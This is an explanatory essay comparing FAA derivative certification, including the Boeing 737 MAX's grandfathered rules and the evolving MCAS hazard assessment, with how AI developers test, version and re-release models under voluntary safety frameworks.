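# Derivative Aircraft Certification, the Boeing 737 MAX, and the Testing of New AI Model Versions

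## How aircraft designs and AI models are approved and updated

In derivative certification, a regulator approves a modified aircraft as a change to a design it has already approved. The manufacturer keeps its original approval, shows that the altered parts meet the rules, and relies on earlier evidence for much of the rest. Regulators approved Boeing's 737 MAX this way in 2017. Two of the aircraft crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people.

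AI developers also change products that they have already tested. They test a model for dangerous abilities, release it, then train it further and release the result under a new name. As in aviation, someone has to decide how much of the earlier evidence still applies to the changed product. Aviation regulations cover this question and have their own vocabulary for it, while AI developers have mostly addressed it in documents that they write themselves.

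### The type certificate and its dated rules

In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves an aircraft design by issuing a type certificate. To get one, a manufacturer must show that the design meets the airworthiness standards, which cover structure, engines, controls, the cockpit and much else. Most of the standards for large passenger aircraft are in Part 25 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The type certificate covers only the design, and each aircraft built to that design needs its own airworthiness certificate before it may fly.

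The FAA keeps amending these standards to improve safety, so what a design must do depends on which dated version of a section applies to it. Section 25.1322, for example, covers the alerts that warn pilots of a fault. Its newer version requires alerts that reach the crew through at least two senses, such as sight and hearing. In a June 2012 presentation, Boeing staff acknowledged that the existing 737 alerts would not satisfy the latest amendment, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), an investigation by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure.

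The current text of eCFR's *§ 21.17 Designation of applicable regulations* requires an applicant with a wholly new design to meet the rules in effect on the day it applies, plus any special conditions, which are extra requirements the FAA sets for a particular design. An application for a large airliner normally lasts five years. A manufacturer that takes longer must apply again or meet the rules in effect on a later date, no more than five years before the certificate is issued. The rules applied to a new design are therefore seldom much older than its certificate.

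The list of rules that a particular design must meet, each in its dated version, is the certification basis. The one for the 737 MAX was a mixture. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by a panel that the FAA convened from its own staff, NASA and nine foreign regulators, sets out what went into it:

- rules as they stood in 1967, when the FAA certified the first 737;
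- rules as they stood when Boeing applied for approval of the MAX;
- rules from various dates in between;
- some rules that took effect after the application and that Boeing chose to meet anyway;
- special conditions, exemptions, some further design requirements, and findings of equivalent safety, in which the FAA accepts another feature in place of literal compliance because it protects people as well.

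The panel calls the special conditions, exemptions and equivalent-safety findings typical of similar projects. The 1967 rules apply because Boeing did not ask for a new certificate.

### Amended certificates and derivatives

A manufacturer that wants to change a certified design can ask the FAA for an amended type certificate, which approves the changed design under the original certificate. A new model approved this way is called a derivative. eCFR's *§ 21.101 Designation of applicable regulations* requires the change, and the areas it affects, to meet the rules in effect when the manufacturer applies, with some exceptions. Areas that the change does not affect need no new assessment, as the Joint Authorities Technical Review explains, and may continue to meet rules from decades earlier. This is usually called grandfathering.

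A manufacturer's obligations therefore depend on what counts as a change, what counts as affected, and how much it may alter before the FAA requires a new certificate. The law has separate tests for "substantial" and "significant" changes. With an amended certificate, the manufacturer does not have to redesign unaffected parts to meet newer rules or prove again what it has already proved.

### Who does the checking

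A type certificate depends on a very large number of individual findings, each stating that a drawing, analysis or test result satisfies a rule. FAA staff make only some of these findings. Federal law lets the agency authorise qualified outsiders to make findings on its behalf, a practice called delegation, and many of these outsiders are the manufacturer's own employees. The FAA has relied on delegation for more than fifty years, and more heavily as aircraft have grown more complex. Regulators in other countries delegate too, because a manufacturer's engineers know the product better than any agency could.

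The FAA set up its current scheme, the Organization Designation Authorization, in November 2005 and put it fully into effect four years later. The FAA authorises a company, and a unit of the company's employees performs the FAA's functions. During the MAX programme these employees were called authorised representatives. The scheme was supposed to hand over well-understood and low-risk items so that FAA engineers could concentrate on whatever was safety-critical or new.

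Authorised representatives are paid by the company whose work they check, which is an obvious difficulty with delegation. In an internal Boeing survey from November 2016, obtained by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 39 percent of the representatives said they had experienced "undue pressure". The survey recorded how staff saw their position and did not identify any incorrect findings they had made. A company may also hold the same delegated authority when it applies for a new type certificate, so any fault in delegation has to be kept separate from faults in the treatment of changed designs.

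### Why airlines want a new model to count as an old one

To command a large airliner, a pilot must also hold a type rating, which is a qualification for that type of aircraft. A division of the FAA decides which rating a new model requires and how much extra training pilots need to switch to it from a related model. It grades that training from level A, the lightest, to level E.

A 2026 draft revision of the FAA's *Flight Standardization Board Report* on the 737 lists every 737, from the first to the MAX, under a single pilot rating, B-737. An FAA board evaluated the MAX for this rating in July and August 2016, comparing the 737-8 with the older 737-800 and examining a course to move pilots from one to the other.

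A shared type rating saves an airline a lot of money, because the airline can assign the same crews to old and new aircraft and train them with a short course on the differences instead of the full course a new rating would require. Boeing designed the MAX with this in mind. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure lists avoiding simulator training among the programme's leading principles. Boeing abandoned that principle only in January 2020, when it recommended simulator training for the aircraft's return to service.

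The type rating and the type certificate are legally separate. Boeing's 757 and 767 have different type certificates, but their pilots share a common rating, so a new certificate for the MAX would not by itself have forced a new rating on the airlines. In practice, the two are connected because the more a manufacturer updates the cockpit to meet newer rules, the less it resembles the one pilots already know. According to a February 2014 FAA paper that the committee quotes, Boeing told the agency that a modern crew-alerting system would greatly affect the type rating and how much training pilots needed to move to the 737-8 from its predecessors. Wanting to keep the old training therefore gave Boeing a reason to keep the old rule as well.

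### The 737 family

The FAA approved the first model, the 737-100, on 15 December 1967 (*Type Certificate Data Sheet A16WE*, 2005). It has added every later 737 model to the same certificate. The FAA sorts the models into the groups below. The 737-7 appears because the 2026 draft adds training requirements for it.

| Group | Models |
|---|---|
| Original 737 | 737-100, -200, -200C |
| 737 Classic | 737-300, -400, -500 |
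| 737 Next Generation (NG) | 737-600, -700, -700C, -800, -900, -900ER |
| 737 MAX | 737-7, -8, -8200, -9 |

The 737-800, a Next Generation aircraft, is easy to confuse with the 737-8, the first MAX, which Boeing sells as the MAX 8. The first three groups contain twelve models, so the 737-8 was the thirteenth 737 model and the twelfth derivative. EASA (2025), the European Union's aviation regulator, also has one data sheet for the whole family, but it files the oldest models under "Classic" and so has three groups where the FAA has four.

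Boeing had been considering an entirely new small airliner since 2005, and in January 2011 the head of its commercial aircraft division told employees that he did not expect to put new engines on the 737. The month before, its European rival Airbus had launched the A320neo, a re-engined aircraft with promised fuel savings of up to 15 percent. In the spring American Airlines, which had bought only from Boeing for more than a decade, told Boeing that it was close to placing a large order with Airbus. Boeing then changed its plans, and by August 2011 it had announced a re-engined 737, the twelfth derivative, with commitments for 496 aircraft. That year Richard Aboulafia, an aviation analyst, estimated that the update would cost about $3 billion, compared with roughly $10 billion for a new design.

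Because the new engines were larger and the 737 sits low to the ground, Boeing mounted them further forward and higher on the wing, and lengthened the nose gear by about eight inches. The aircraft also became more than 6,500 pounds heavier and got a longer tail cone and a modernised flight deck. In the June 2012 paper that opened the discussion of the certification basis, Boeing listed 201 changes from the 737-800: 56 to the airframe, 94 to systems, 36 to propulsion and 15 to payload.

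Together these changes made the nose more likely to pitch up in certain flight conditions. Boeing countered this with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down. The FAA issued the amended type certificate for the 737-8 on 8 March 2017, and the aircraft entered airline service that May.

On 29 October 2018 Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157. MCAS played a critical part in both accidents. The FAA grounded the MAX in the United States on 13 March.

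### How developers build and name AI models

Developers train large language models, the kind of AI behind most current chatbots and software agents, in two broad stages. In pre-training, the developer starts with a network whose internal settings, called weights, are random, and adjusts them until the network predicts the next fragment of text well across an enormous collection of writing and code. The resulting base model contains a great deal of knowledge but does not reliably follow instructions. Post-training covers all later changes to the weights. The developer may train the model on examples of good answers, on people's ratings of its answers, or on math and programming problems whose answers a computer can check. Post-training largely determines how the model behaves, including what it refuses to do, and can also make it more capable.

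Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually on a smaller and more specific dataset. It makes up much of post-training. Customers can also fine-tune a model if the developer offers the service or has published the weights.

A model version is a released model that the developer presents as a successor or update to an earlier one. The amount of change between versions varies widely. One version may come from a new pre-training run, another from new post-training on the old base model, and a third from a light round of fine-tuning. Outsiders often cannot tell which, because developers tend to say little about training.

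An AI model's version number does not show how much the model has changed. Developers choose the number as they like, and no rule ties a step from 4 to 4.1, or from 4 to 5, to any amount of new data, computing power or altered behaviour. The smaller step may mark the larger change. FAA documents list an aircraft's marketing name and the model on its certificate in separate columns. AI models have no equivalent of the certificated name, since even the dated identifiers that some developers attach to their releases are labels the developers choose themselves.

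### How developers test AI models

In the United States, no agency has to approve an AI model before its release. The evidence about a model's safety comes mostly from evaluations, which are tests that the developer runs or invites others to run. Capability evaluations measure what a model can do when someone tries hard to get it to perform. Other evaluations measure what it tends to do unprompted, or how well its safeguards hold. METR, a research organisation that also evaluates AI models, describes Anthropic's tests of its model Claude 3.7 Sonnet for biological risk in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The tests included trials of how much the model helped novices, tests of whether it could automate parts of the work of acquiring a pathogen, and a public set of laboratory questions.

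Developers often publish a system card when they release a model. This document describes the model, its evaluation results and its safeguards. It is more like a test report than a certificate, because the developer decides most of what goes into it, including whether a given result comes from the new version or an earlier one.

A safety framework is the standing policy behind these documents. In it, a developer states when it will assess its models for severe risks and what it will do in response to the results. Most frameworks set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger protection. One of OpenAI's thresholds, for instance, is the ability to give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The developer commits to adding safeguards if evaluations suggest that a model has reached a threshold, or to holding the model back until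 it has them.

Companies began to publish such policies voluntarily in September 2023, and by December 2025 METR had counted twelve. Nine of the twelve addressed when or how often the developer must run its evaluations. A California law, Senate Bill 53, now requires large developers of frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose systems, to write, publish and comply with such a policy.

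## When a changed aircraft may keep its old rules

The Changed Product Rule is the usual name for two sections of US aviation law, § 21.19 and § 21.101 of Title 14. Under § 21.19, the FAA decides whether a change is so extensive that the manufacturer must apply for a new type certificate. If it is not, § 21.101 determines which dated version of each rule the aircraft has to meet. The starting point is § 21.101(a), which requires the change and the areas it affects to meet current rules. Under § 21.101(b), the manufacturer may use an older version if:

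- the change is not significant;
- the change does not affect the area in question;
- meeting the current rule would not contribute materially to safety; or
- meeting the current rule would be impractical.

Even then, the manufacturer cannot use rules older than those in the certification basis of the aircraft it is changing. Aircraft of 6,000 pounds or less, and non-turbine helicopters of 3,000 pounds or less, keep their existing rules unless the FAA requires later ones in a particular case.

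### How the rule came about

Before the early 1940s, a manufacturer that changed a certified aircraft, even just by fitting a different engine, had to apply for a new type certificate and meet the rules in force at the time. The FAA recalled in the Federal Register (2000) that this was not much of a burden, because the rules barely changed over short periods. Then technology began to advance quickly and the rules changed with it, so the FAA's predecessor began requiring a new certificate only for quite extensive changes.

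Before the Changed Product Rule, a manufacturer making a smaller change could choose between the rules in its existing certificate and the current ones. The FAA could require newer rules only if it showed that the old ones did not adequately cover a new feature. It could not require them simply to make the aircraft safer.

Manufacturers were designing fewer new aircraft and keeping old ones in production for decades. Each model might differ little from the one before it, but after several rounds of changes an aircraft could be very different from the original and still not have to meet many recent rules. Some aircraft in production in 2000 had evolved from models certified 25 years earlier. The FAA did not consider them unsafe, because they had features that met the intent of most current standards. International concern was also growing that changed designs had an unfair advantage over new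 ones, which had to meet later rules.

The FAA joined an international task force on the problem in 1989, proposed a rule in 1997 and published the final version in June 2000. It first required large airliners to comply from December 2001, then postponed the date to June 2003. Current rules now apply by default, and the applicant has to show why it should not have to meet them.

The proposal drew more than 90 comments. Hiller Aircraft argued that the FAA already had all the power it needed, and Fairchild Aircraft suspected that the real concern was trade. The FAA replied that worries about competition had helped prompt the rule but that safety justified it. Britain's Civil Aviation Authority, by contrast, thought the FAA was moving towards accepting more change before requiring a new certificate, and it wanted a definite limit on how much a manufacturer could change. Section 21.19 still sets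 no numerical limit.

### When a change needs a new certificate

The FAA's advisory circular *Establishing the Certification Basis of Changed Aeronautical Products* (2016) divides the process into eight steps. Applicants may use another method, but those who choose this one must follow all of it. The European, Canadian and Brazilian regulators have adopted the same tables of examples.

An applicant first identifies the baseline product, the single configuration it intends to modify. It then lists the changes in broad terms, such as "fuselage plug" (a section inserted to lengthen the fuselage).

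The next step is to check that the change is not substantial. Under § 21.19, a change is substantial if it is so extensive that the FAA would need a "substantially complete investigation" of whether the aircraft meets the rules. The FAA judges this by how much of the existing evidence is still usable. If the models and methods that supported the original findings no longer work for the changed aircraft, the applicant cannot argue from similarity and must apply for a new certificate. The FAA's examples of substantial changes to airliners include changes from four engines to two, from a high wing to a low wing, and from subsonic to supersonic flight.

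An aircraft that needs a new certificate must meet all the latest rules, but the FAA may still accept old compliance data that remain valid for the changed design. A new certificate differs from an amended one mainly in which rules the manufacturer has to satisfy.

### When a change is significant

If a change is not substantial, the applicant can agree to meet current rules, and the change needs no further classification. If it does not agree, it sorts its changes into groups of related changes. Changes are related if one cannot exist without another or makes another necessary. For example, carrying more passengers may require a longer fuselage, which adds weight, which may in turn require more thrust. Those three changes form one group. Modernising the avionics at the same time is usually a separate change, because carrying more passengers does not depend on it.

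The FAA assesses each group separately. A group is automatically significant if any of the following is true:

- The aircraft does not keep its general configuration.
- It does not keep its principles of construction, meaning its materials or building methods.
- The assumptions that the manufacturer used to certify the baseline product are no longer valid, for instance because an unpressurised aircraft becomes a pressurised one.

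Whether a change is significant depends on its effect on the whole aircraft. A manufacturer can completely redesign a component without making a significant change, while a fairly small addition such as winglets can be significant because it alters how the aircraft performs. A new model name does not determine whether a change is significant. The FAA also cannot call a change significant just because a valuable newer safety requirement would otherwise not apply to the aircraft.

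The circular has long tables of classified examples. These are some of the ones for airliners:

| Part of the aircraft | Substantial | Significant | Not significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engines | Two engines move from the wings to the body | Thrust rises by more than 10 percent | A different engine in the same position adds less than 10 percent |
| Wings | A high wing becomes a low wing | Span or sweep changes in a way that requires extensive work on the wing | New shape for the wing-tip caps |
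| Materials | An all-metal aircraft becomes all-composite | Primary structure changes from metal to composite | Brakes change from steel to carbon |
| Fuselage length | No example | A longer or shorter cabin | A small change from reshaping the nose or tail |
| Avionics | No example | A highly integrated system replaces separate ones | One integrated system replaces another |

The FAA also warns that moving the engines to fit ones of a different size, as Boeing did on the MAX, can affect performance and handling and so make the change significant.

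Earlier changes also count if they are of a kind that adds up, such as increases in weight, thrust or fuselage length. The FAA regards an increase in design weight of more than 10 percent as significant. If a manufacturer has already raised an aircraft's weight by 4 percent and then by 3 percent, and now proposes another 5, the FAA treats this as an increase of about 12 percent, which is significant even though none of the three increases would be alone.

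The count goes back only to the last time the manufacturer brought the relevant rules up to date. If it had done so when it made the 3 percent increase, only the latest 5 percent would count. If it has never done so, all the earlier changes count as well. In another FAA example, two derivatives have kept the original version of a rule on damage tolerance, meaning how well a structure copes with cracks and other damage. When the manufacturer proposes a third change, it has to consider the related effects of all three and determine whether a later version of the rule should now apply.

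In principle, a series of small changes can also add up to a substantial one. But the applicant compares its design with a baseline product, which may itself be a recent derivative. Regulators have since proposed a fixed comparison point for this test.

The applicant proposes a classification and the FAA makes the final decision. Under the FAA's *How to Establish the Certification Basis for Changed Aeronautical Products* (2017), an order to its staff, the project manager at a local certification office makes the preliminary finding and the directorate above normally makes the final one. The directorate makes no ruling on projects where a delegated organisation does not have to send the FAA a notification letter. The order treats those changes as not significant from the start, provided the organisation follows its approved procedures.

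### What counts as an affected area

When a change is significant, current rules apply to the parts the manufacturer alters and to unaltered parts that now work differently. Winglets, for instance, put more load on the wing. Even if the structure inside the wing is strong enough to carry that load without redesign, it is still an affected area, and the manufacturer must show that it meets the current structural rules.

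A change can also affect only part of a component. If a manufacturer changes the fitting that holds a passenger seat, it must check the seat's structure again, but the old flammability finding can stand because the change does not affect the fabric.

The 2000 rule did not express this limit clearly. It required an applicant to show that the "changed product" met the applicable rules, and "product" legally means the whole aircraft, engine or propeller. Read literally, the rule would have required a manufacturer to show again that the entire aircraft complied, at least with its old rules. The FAA had never intended this or required it in practice, according to the Federal Register's *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (2012). The agency therefore replaced "changed product" with "change and areas affected by the change", effective February 2013.

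Boeing and Transport Canada, the Canadian regulator, sent the only two comments. Boeing worried that establishing the certification basis for changes it considered significant might take more administrative work, and it suggested different wording. The FAA said the suggestions needed further evaluation and did not adopt them.

Transport Canada raised a more serious objection. It feared that manufacturers could now assess a change only by its effect on one system or area, and that they might judge several changes one by one without considering their total effect on the aircraft. The FAA replied in *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (2013) that Transport Canada had confused two issues. The revision dealt with how much of the aircraft an applicant had to show was compliant. It did not alter the test for significance, which still covered the whole aircraft and all relevant earlier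 changes.

The FAA was right about the wording, because both of those requirements survived. But the applicant still identifies the affected areas, and if it wrongly leaves one out, the old finding for that area stands and nobody has to look at it again.

### Exceptions for areas that are affected

A manufacturer may be able to keep an old rule even for an area that the change affects. One way is to show that meeting the current rule would not materially improve safety, because the existing design or its service record already demonstrates a comparable level of safety.

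The FAA also allows this exception for a "secondary change," which has no purpose of its own and only restores what the aircraft could do before some larger alteration. The change must not create a need for new operating limitations, a revised flight manual or special conditions. The FAA expects such cases to be obvious, and a change does not qualify if the applicant has trouble showing that it does.

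The other way is to show that compliance would be impractical, meaning its cost is out of proportion to the gain in safety. The applicant cannot rely on its own lack of money or on the cost of revising drawings and paperwork. It can argue that the new rule would force a complex redesign and leave the aircraft with different parts and manufacturing processes from the rest of its family, but it must also show that the existing fleet has no history of the problem the new rule addresses.

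Finally, the FAA checks whether the resulting list of rules is adequate. It can require a later rule, or write special conditions, for features that the old rules did not anticipate. For example, an older airliner's certification basis may not require lightning protection for flight-critical electronics. If the manufacturer installs an electronic air-data display, the FAA will require that protection even though it does not consider the change significant.

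### A stretched airliner, step by step

In one of the circular's examples, a manufacturer wants to lengthen an airliner by 20 feet. The example is mostly about cost, but the circular's general guidance is enough to work out the rest.

1. **Identify the change.** The manufacturer wants to extend the fuselage so that the aircraft can carry more passengers. The aircraft becomes heavier, so the manufacturer replaces its two-wheel landing gear with a four-wheel design.
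2. **Is it substantial?** No. The tables list a longer cabin as a significant change, so the manufacturer can keep its type certificate.
3. **Will the manufacturer meet all the current rules?** No. It would like to leave the access covers on the fuel tanks as they are.
4. **Group the changes.** The extra length, the extra weight and the new landing gear all belong together.
5. **Is the group significant?** Yes. A longer cabin changes the general configuration and invalidates some of the assumptions behind the original certification.
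6. **Does it affect the covers?** Yes. Nobody is altering them, but the new landing gear will throw debris at the wing in a different pattern.
7. **Does an exception apply?** No. The current rule requires covers that resist fire and likely impacts. Large jets had two accidents from this hazard in 200 million departures, and in one of them more than 10 percent of the passengers died. The manufacturer expects to build over 2,000 aircraft, each making five flights a day. At the historical rate, a fleet of 2,000 would have one such accident about every 27 years. Better covers would cost very little, so the FAA considers compliance practical.
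8. **Is the list of rules adequate?** Yes, once it includes the current rule for the covers.

Now suppose the manufacturer could keep the two-wheel landing gear and debris still hit the wing in the same pattern. The longer cabin would still be a significant change, but the covers would no longer be an affected area. Under § 21.101, the covers could stay on the old rule, and the manufacturer would not have to argue about cost.

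In this case, the FAA can require better covers in other ways. A separate operating rule requires them, and the agency can refuse a certificate over weak covers where debris is likely to strike, because it considers them an unsafe feature. Many newer rules have no such backup, so whether they apply depends on the boundary of the affected area.

Cost can also affect whether an aircraft may keep an old rule. In another example, a company converts a passenger aircraft into a freighter. The rule concerns a sudden loss of pressure in flight, which can collapse the floor, and the newer version requires the structure to survive a hole of 5.74 square feet. The original aircraft could survive a hole of 1.1 square feet. The company's reinforcements raise this to 3.65 at the front and 2.65 at the back, and going further would require major work on the floor beams. The FAA accepts the old rule, reasoning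 that the design is "nearly in full compliance" with the newer one.

That description is generous for a structure that can withstand a hole only 64 percent of the required size in one place and 46 percent in the other. The hazard had also caused four accidents in 200 million departures, twice as many as the fuel tank covers had. The FAA gave weight to how much the company had improved on the original design, but the clearest difference between the two cases is that stronger covers were cheap, unlike stronger floor beams.

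### The case for keeping old rules

The FAA's main argument for grandfathering is that service experience is good evidence of safety. If a design is well understood and has performed acceptably, the agency sees little sense in making the manufacturer change it just to meet a new standard. It makes exceptions where it wrote the new standard to correct a deficiency in that design, and where the service experience is not relevant to the new standard.

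The circular illustrates this with a fuel valve for the auxiliary power unit, a small engine that supplies an aircraft with power on the ground. A newer rule requires an indicator that shows pilots the valve's position. The manufacturer of a derivative wants to keep its existing valve, which lacks one but has worked reliably over a very large number of flights. The system already blocks a start if the valve is in the wrong position, and the manufacturer has improved the system's warning to the crew. The FAA presents this as a good basis for keeping the old rule, since a position indicator would add little.

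In the 2000 Federal Register notice, the FAA said that applying later standards to unaffected areas could reduce safety, because new designs can have unforeseen problems. It could also be unreasonably expensive. The FAA holds that manufacturers should spend their resources where they produce the largest gains in safety, and full compliance with every new rule can cost a great deal for a small improvement.

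Another argument for lighter requirements is that they bring safety improvements into service sooner. One commenter on the 2000 rule predicted that the extra cost of certification would stop manufacturers from changing existing designs at all, even to make them safer. The FAA disagreed that the rule would discourage changes. The commenter's argument seems strongest for a single optional improvement, such as better brakes, which a manufacturer might well abandon if it required a lot of extra work. It is weaker for a whole new model, which a manufacturer usually has strong commercial reasons to build anyway.

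Defenders of grandfathering can also point out that when the FAA adopts a new standard, it considers whether to impose it on aircraft already in production or in service, without waiting for a manufacturer to change the design. The European Association of Aerospace Industries thought the FAA should decide then how far the standard should reach. The FAA replied that deciding for a whole fleet is different from deciding for one changed aircraft, because the costs and benefits differ.

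### The case against, and the accident record

The weakness of grandfathering is that old rules can persist for as long as a manufacturer keeps updating the same design. Regulators often adopt new rules in response to accidents. In 2001, for example, the FAA adopted stricter requirements on ignition sources in fuel tanks, after a tank exploded on TWA flight 800 in July 1996 and killed all 230 people on board. A new design must meet such rules, but a derivative may avoid them if the change does not affect the area they cover or if the manufacturer can justify an exception, unless the FAA has made the rule retroactive.

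Service experience is also less informative about rare hazards than it may appear. Accidents involving fuel tank covers, for example, happened about once in every 100 million departures. An aircraft family with that risk would have a 61 percent chance of making 50 million flights without such an accident, so a clean record would be very weak evidence about whether it needed better covers. The record also comes from the old configuration, so it is useful only if the change has not affected the relevant conditions.

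The FAA acknowledges that modifying an existing structure often costs more than including the same feature in a new design. Under the cost test, a manufacturer with an old design may therefore find it easier to show that a new rule is impractical. This is reasonable for each rule considered separately, but over several derivatives it can leave the oldest designs with the most exceptions.

The accident figures in the circular don't show whether derivatives crash more often than new types, because they count all large jets together. Simply comparing accident rates would not show this either. A derivative usually enters service years or decades after the original model, so if flying has become safer in the meantime, the derivative will look safer than its predecessor whichever rules it meets. A new type from the same period is a fairer comparison, but the two may fly for different airlines,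 on different routes and in very different numbers.

Fatal accidents are also so rare that one or two can greatly change a model's accident rate. The MAX had two in less than two years of service. A sound study would have to match aircraft by period, operator and number of flights, and then separate the accidents that involved grandfathered features from the rest. Without such a study, accident rates do not support either side, and the argument has to rest on how the rule works in particular cases.

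## How MCAS outgrew its safety assessment

The MAX's larger engines changed how the aircraft handled at a high angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. Lift increases with this angle until the air stops following the wing's upper surface and the wing stalls. A pilot who keeps raising the nose should have to pull harder on the control column, because the growing force discourages the pilot from raising it too far.

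In some conditions, the force needed to pull back on the MAX's controls did not grow enough as the angle of attack increased. Engine housings produce little lift in normal flight but much more at a high angle of attack, and Boeing had mounted the new ones further ahead of the aircraft's centre of gravity. Their lift pushed the nose up just when the pilot should have felt more resistance. US rules prohibit control forces so light that a pilot is in danger of over-controlling the aircraft. Boeing's engineers found the problem early in 2012, according to the news site ThePrint, and developed MCAS to deal with it.

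### How MCAS worked

Two sets of surfaces on the tail control an airliner's pitch. The control column moves the elevators, and an electric motor tilts the much larger horizontal stabiliser in front of them. Pilots trim the aircraft by tilting the stabiliser with switches on the control wheel, so that they do not have to hold a constant force on the column. If the motor malfunctions, they can disconnect it with cut-out switches and trim by turning a wheel by hand.

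MCAS used the same motor to push the nose down, so that the pilot had to pull harder to raise it. The official Indonesian investigation of the Lion Air crash, KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), describes how the version on the first MAX aircraft worked:

1. A vane on each side of the aircraft measured the angle of attack. Two flight control computers took turns running MCAS from one flight to the next, and each used only the vane on its own side.
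2. MCAS activated if the autopilot was off, the flaps were up and the measured angle exceeded a threshold, which varied with speed.
3. It then moved the stabiliser nose-down, by an amount that depended on the angle and the speed.
4. Once the angle fell below a lower threshold, MCAS moved the stabiliser back to where it had started.
5. The pilots could stop or reverse the movement at any time with their trim switches. Doing so reset MCAS after a delay of five seconds.
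6. If the measured angle was still too high after the reset, MCAS moved the stabiliser nose-down again.

When the sensor works, the angle falls and the sequence ends. If the sensor is stuck at a high reading, MCAS activates again five seconds after the pilots release the trim switches, no matter how often they correct it.

Boeing assumed that pilots would trim all the way back to neutral after each MCAS activation. However, MCAS moved the stabiliser by a fixed amount from its current position (FAA, 2020). If the pilots trimmed only part of the way back, the next activation started from a worse position.

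Boeing also had to override an existing protection. On the previous 737 generation, pulling the column back stopped the motor from moving the stabiliser nose-down. MCAS needed to move the stabiliser nose-down while the pilot was pulling, so Boeing changed a switch under the first officer's column to allow this whenever MCAS was active. Pilots who responded to MCAS by pulling back, as most would, no longer stopped the stabiliser.

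### From high speed to low speed

Boeing originally designed MCAS for high-speed wind-up turns, a test manoeuvre in which the pilot gradually tightens a turn to increase the load on the wings. At that stage MCAS could move the stabiliser by up to 0.6 degrees, out of a total range of about 17 degrees.

In March 2016, a year before the FAA certified the MAX, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds to improve how the aircraft behaved near a stall with the wings level and the flaps up. Air exerts less force on a control surface at low speed, so the stabiliser has to move further to have the same effect. KNKT confirms that the new limit was 2.5 degrees at low speed, more than four times the previous maximum, falling to 0.65 degrees at high speed.

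The Joint Authorities Technical Review described this as a change from a "relatively benign" system to a "much more aggressive" one, and asked whether poor communication had contributed to the failure to address the change's consequences.

The change also made the pilots' reaction time far more important. In the Lion Air data, MCAS moved the stabiliser about a quarter of a degree per second. At that rate, the original 0.6 degrees would have taken a little over two seconds, so MCAS would usually have finished before a pilot worked out what was happening. Moving the stabiliser 2.5 degrees took nine or ten seconds, so a pilot who reacted quickly could now stop most of the movement instead of having to correct all of it.

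### The hazard assessment

Manufacturers begin a safety assessment by asking what would happen if a system stopped working or worked when it should not. They classify each failure by severity, and its category determines how rare it must be. They later analyze individual parts to check whether the design meets that limit.

The table gives the categories and the limits that KNKT attributes to the FAA's 1988 guidance, which had no separate "hazardous" category.

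| Category | Effect of the failure | Limit in the 1988 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins or slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 100,000 |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins or significantly more work | 1 in 10 million |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin, or so much work that the crew cannot be relied on to do it accurately or completely | None given |
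| Catastrophic | The aircraft cannot continue safe flight and landing | 1 in a billion |

European guidance uses all four categories and is less strict about major failures. It allows roughly one major failure in 100,000 flight hours, one hazardous failure in ten million and one catastrophic failure in a billion.

Boeing first assessed MCAS in late 2012, using pilots in a full-motion engineering simulator. It considered two main failures and rated both as major. In one, MCAS wrongly moved the stabiliser by the full 0.6 degrees, and in the other the stabiliser ran nose-down for three seconds. A later Boeing slide for Congress, transcribed in *From Boeing presentation to Congressional Hearing page 16 of 45*, limits that rating to normal flight. Boeing rated unintended activation as hazardous in a wider range of conditions, including wind-up turns.

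These ratings depended on how Boeing expected pilots to respond. Drawing on FAA guidance, it assumed that pilots would:

- readily notice the unwanted movement;
- counter it with the normal controls, without a special procedure or exceptional skill or strength;
- immediately trim away the extra force on the column; and
- follow the memorised procedure for a runaway stabiliser if the movement continued.

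Federal guidance assumed that pilots would respond to such a failure within four seconds. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and considered the result catastrophic.

The simulator tests also left out most of what pilots would experience in a real failure. Boeing's engineers moved the stabiliser directly instead of simulating a faulty sensor. The test pilots felt the column grow heavy and saw the trim wheel turn, but they got no stall warning and no alerts about conflicting airspeeds and altitudes, all of which a false angle-of-attack reading can trigger. Boeing did not describe these effects in the relevant safety reports either.

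### What Boeing reassessed in 2016

Boeing revisited the hazard ratings when it expanded MCAS. Pilots tried the new 2.5-degree movement in the simulator at low speed and rated the hazard minor. Boeing kept the 2012 results for high speed because the movement limit there had barely changed. The high-speed results were more severe, so the overall rating stayed at major.

Boeing decided that the three-second failure did not need a new simulator test at low speed, because the stabiliser would not reach its limit in that time. This was true, but it was reassuring only if pilots intervened within three seconds. If they took longer, the new version of MCAS could move the stabiliser much further than the old one.

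Boeing again did not test a faulty sensor together with the alerts it would cause. The failures that KNKT describes also involve one continuous movement of the stabiliser, whereas a faulty sensor would move it repeatedly. The 2.5-degree limit applied to each movement separately. Satcom Guru's *flawed assumptions pave path to disaster* (2019), an analyst's blog post, argues that repeated activation effectively gave a malfunctioning MCAS unlimited authority, and that Boeing should have rated the failure as hazardous.

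Ten MCAS activations are no more dangerous than one if the pilot trims fully back after each, because every activation then starts from the same position. This is the simplest defence of Boeing's rating, but it relies on the pilot trimming fully back every time, while dealing with the stall warning and other alerts and perhaps without knowing what is causing the problem.

### How one sensor came to look acceptable

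Suppose, using a made-up figure, that an angle-of-attack sensor gives a falsely high reading once in every ten million flight hours. If pilots can be relied on to correct MCAS, the failure is classed as major and the sensor is reliable enough. If they cannot, the same failure may cause a crash, so it is classed as catastrophic and the sensor fails a hundred times too often. The obvious solution is to activate MCAS only when two sensors agree. If their failures are independent, both would give a false reading in the same hour only once in 100 trillion hours.

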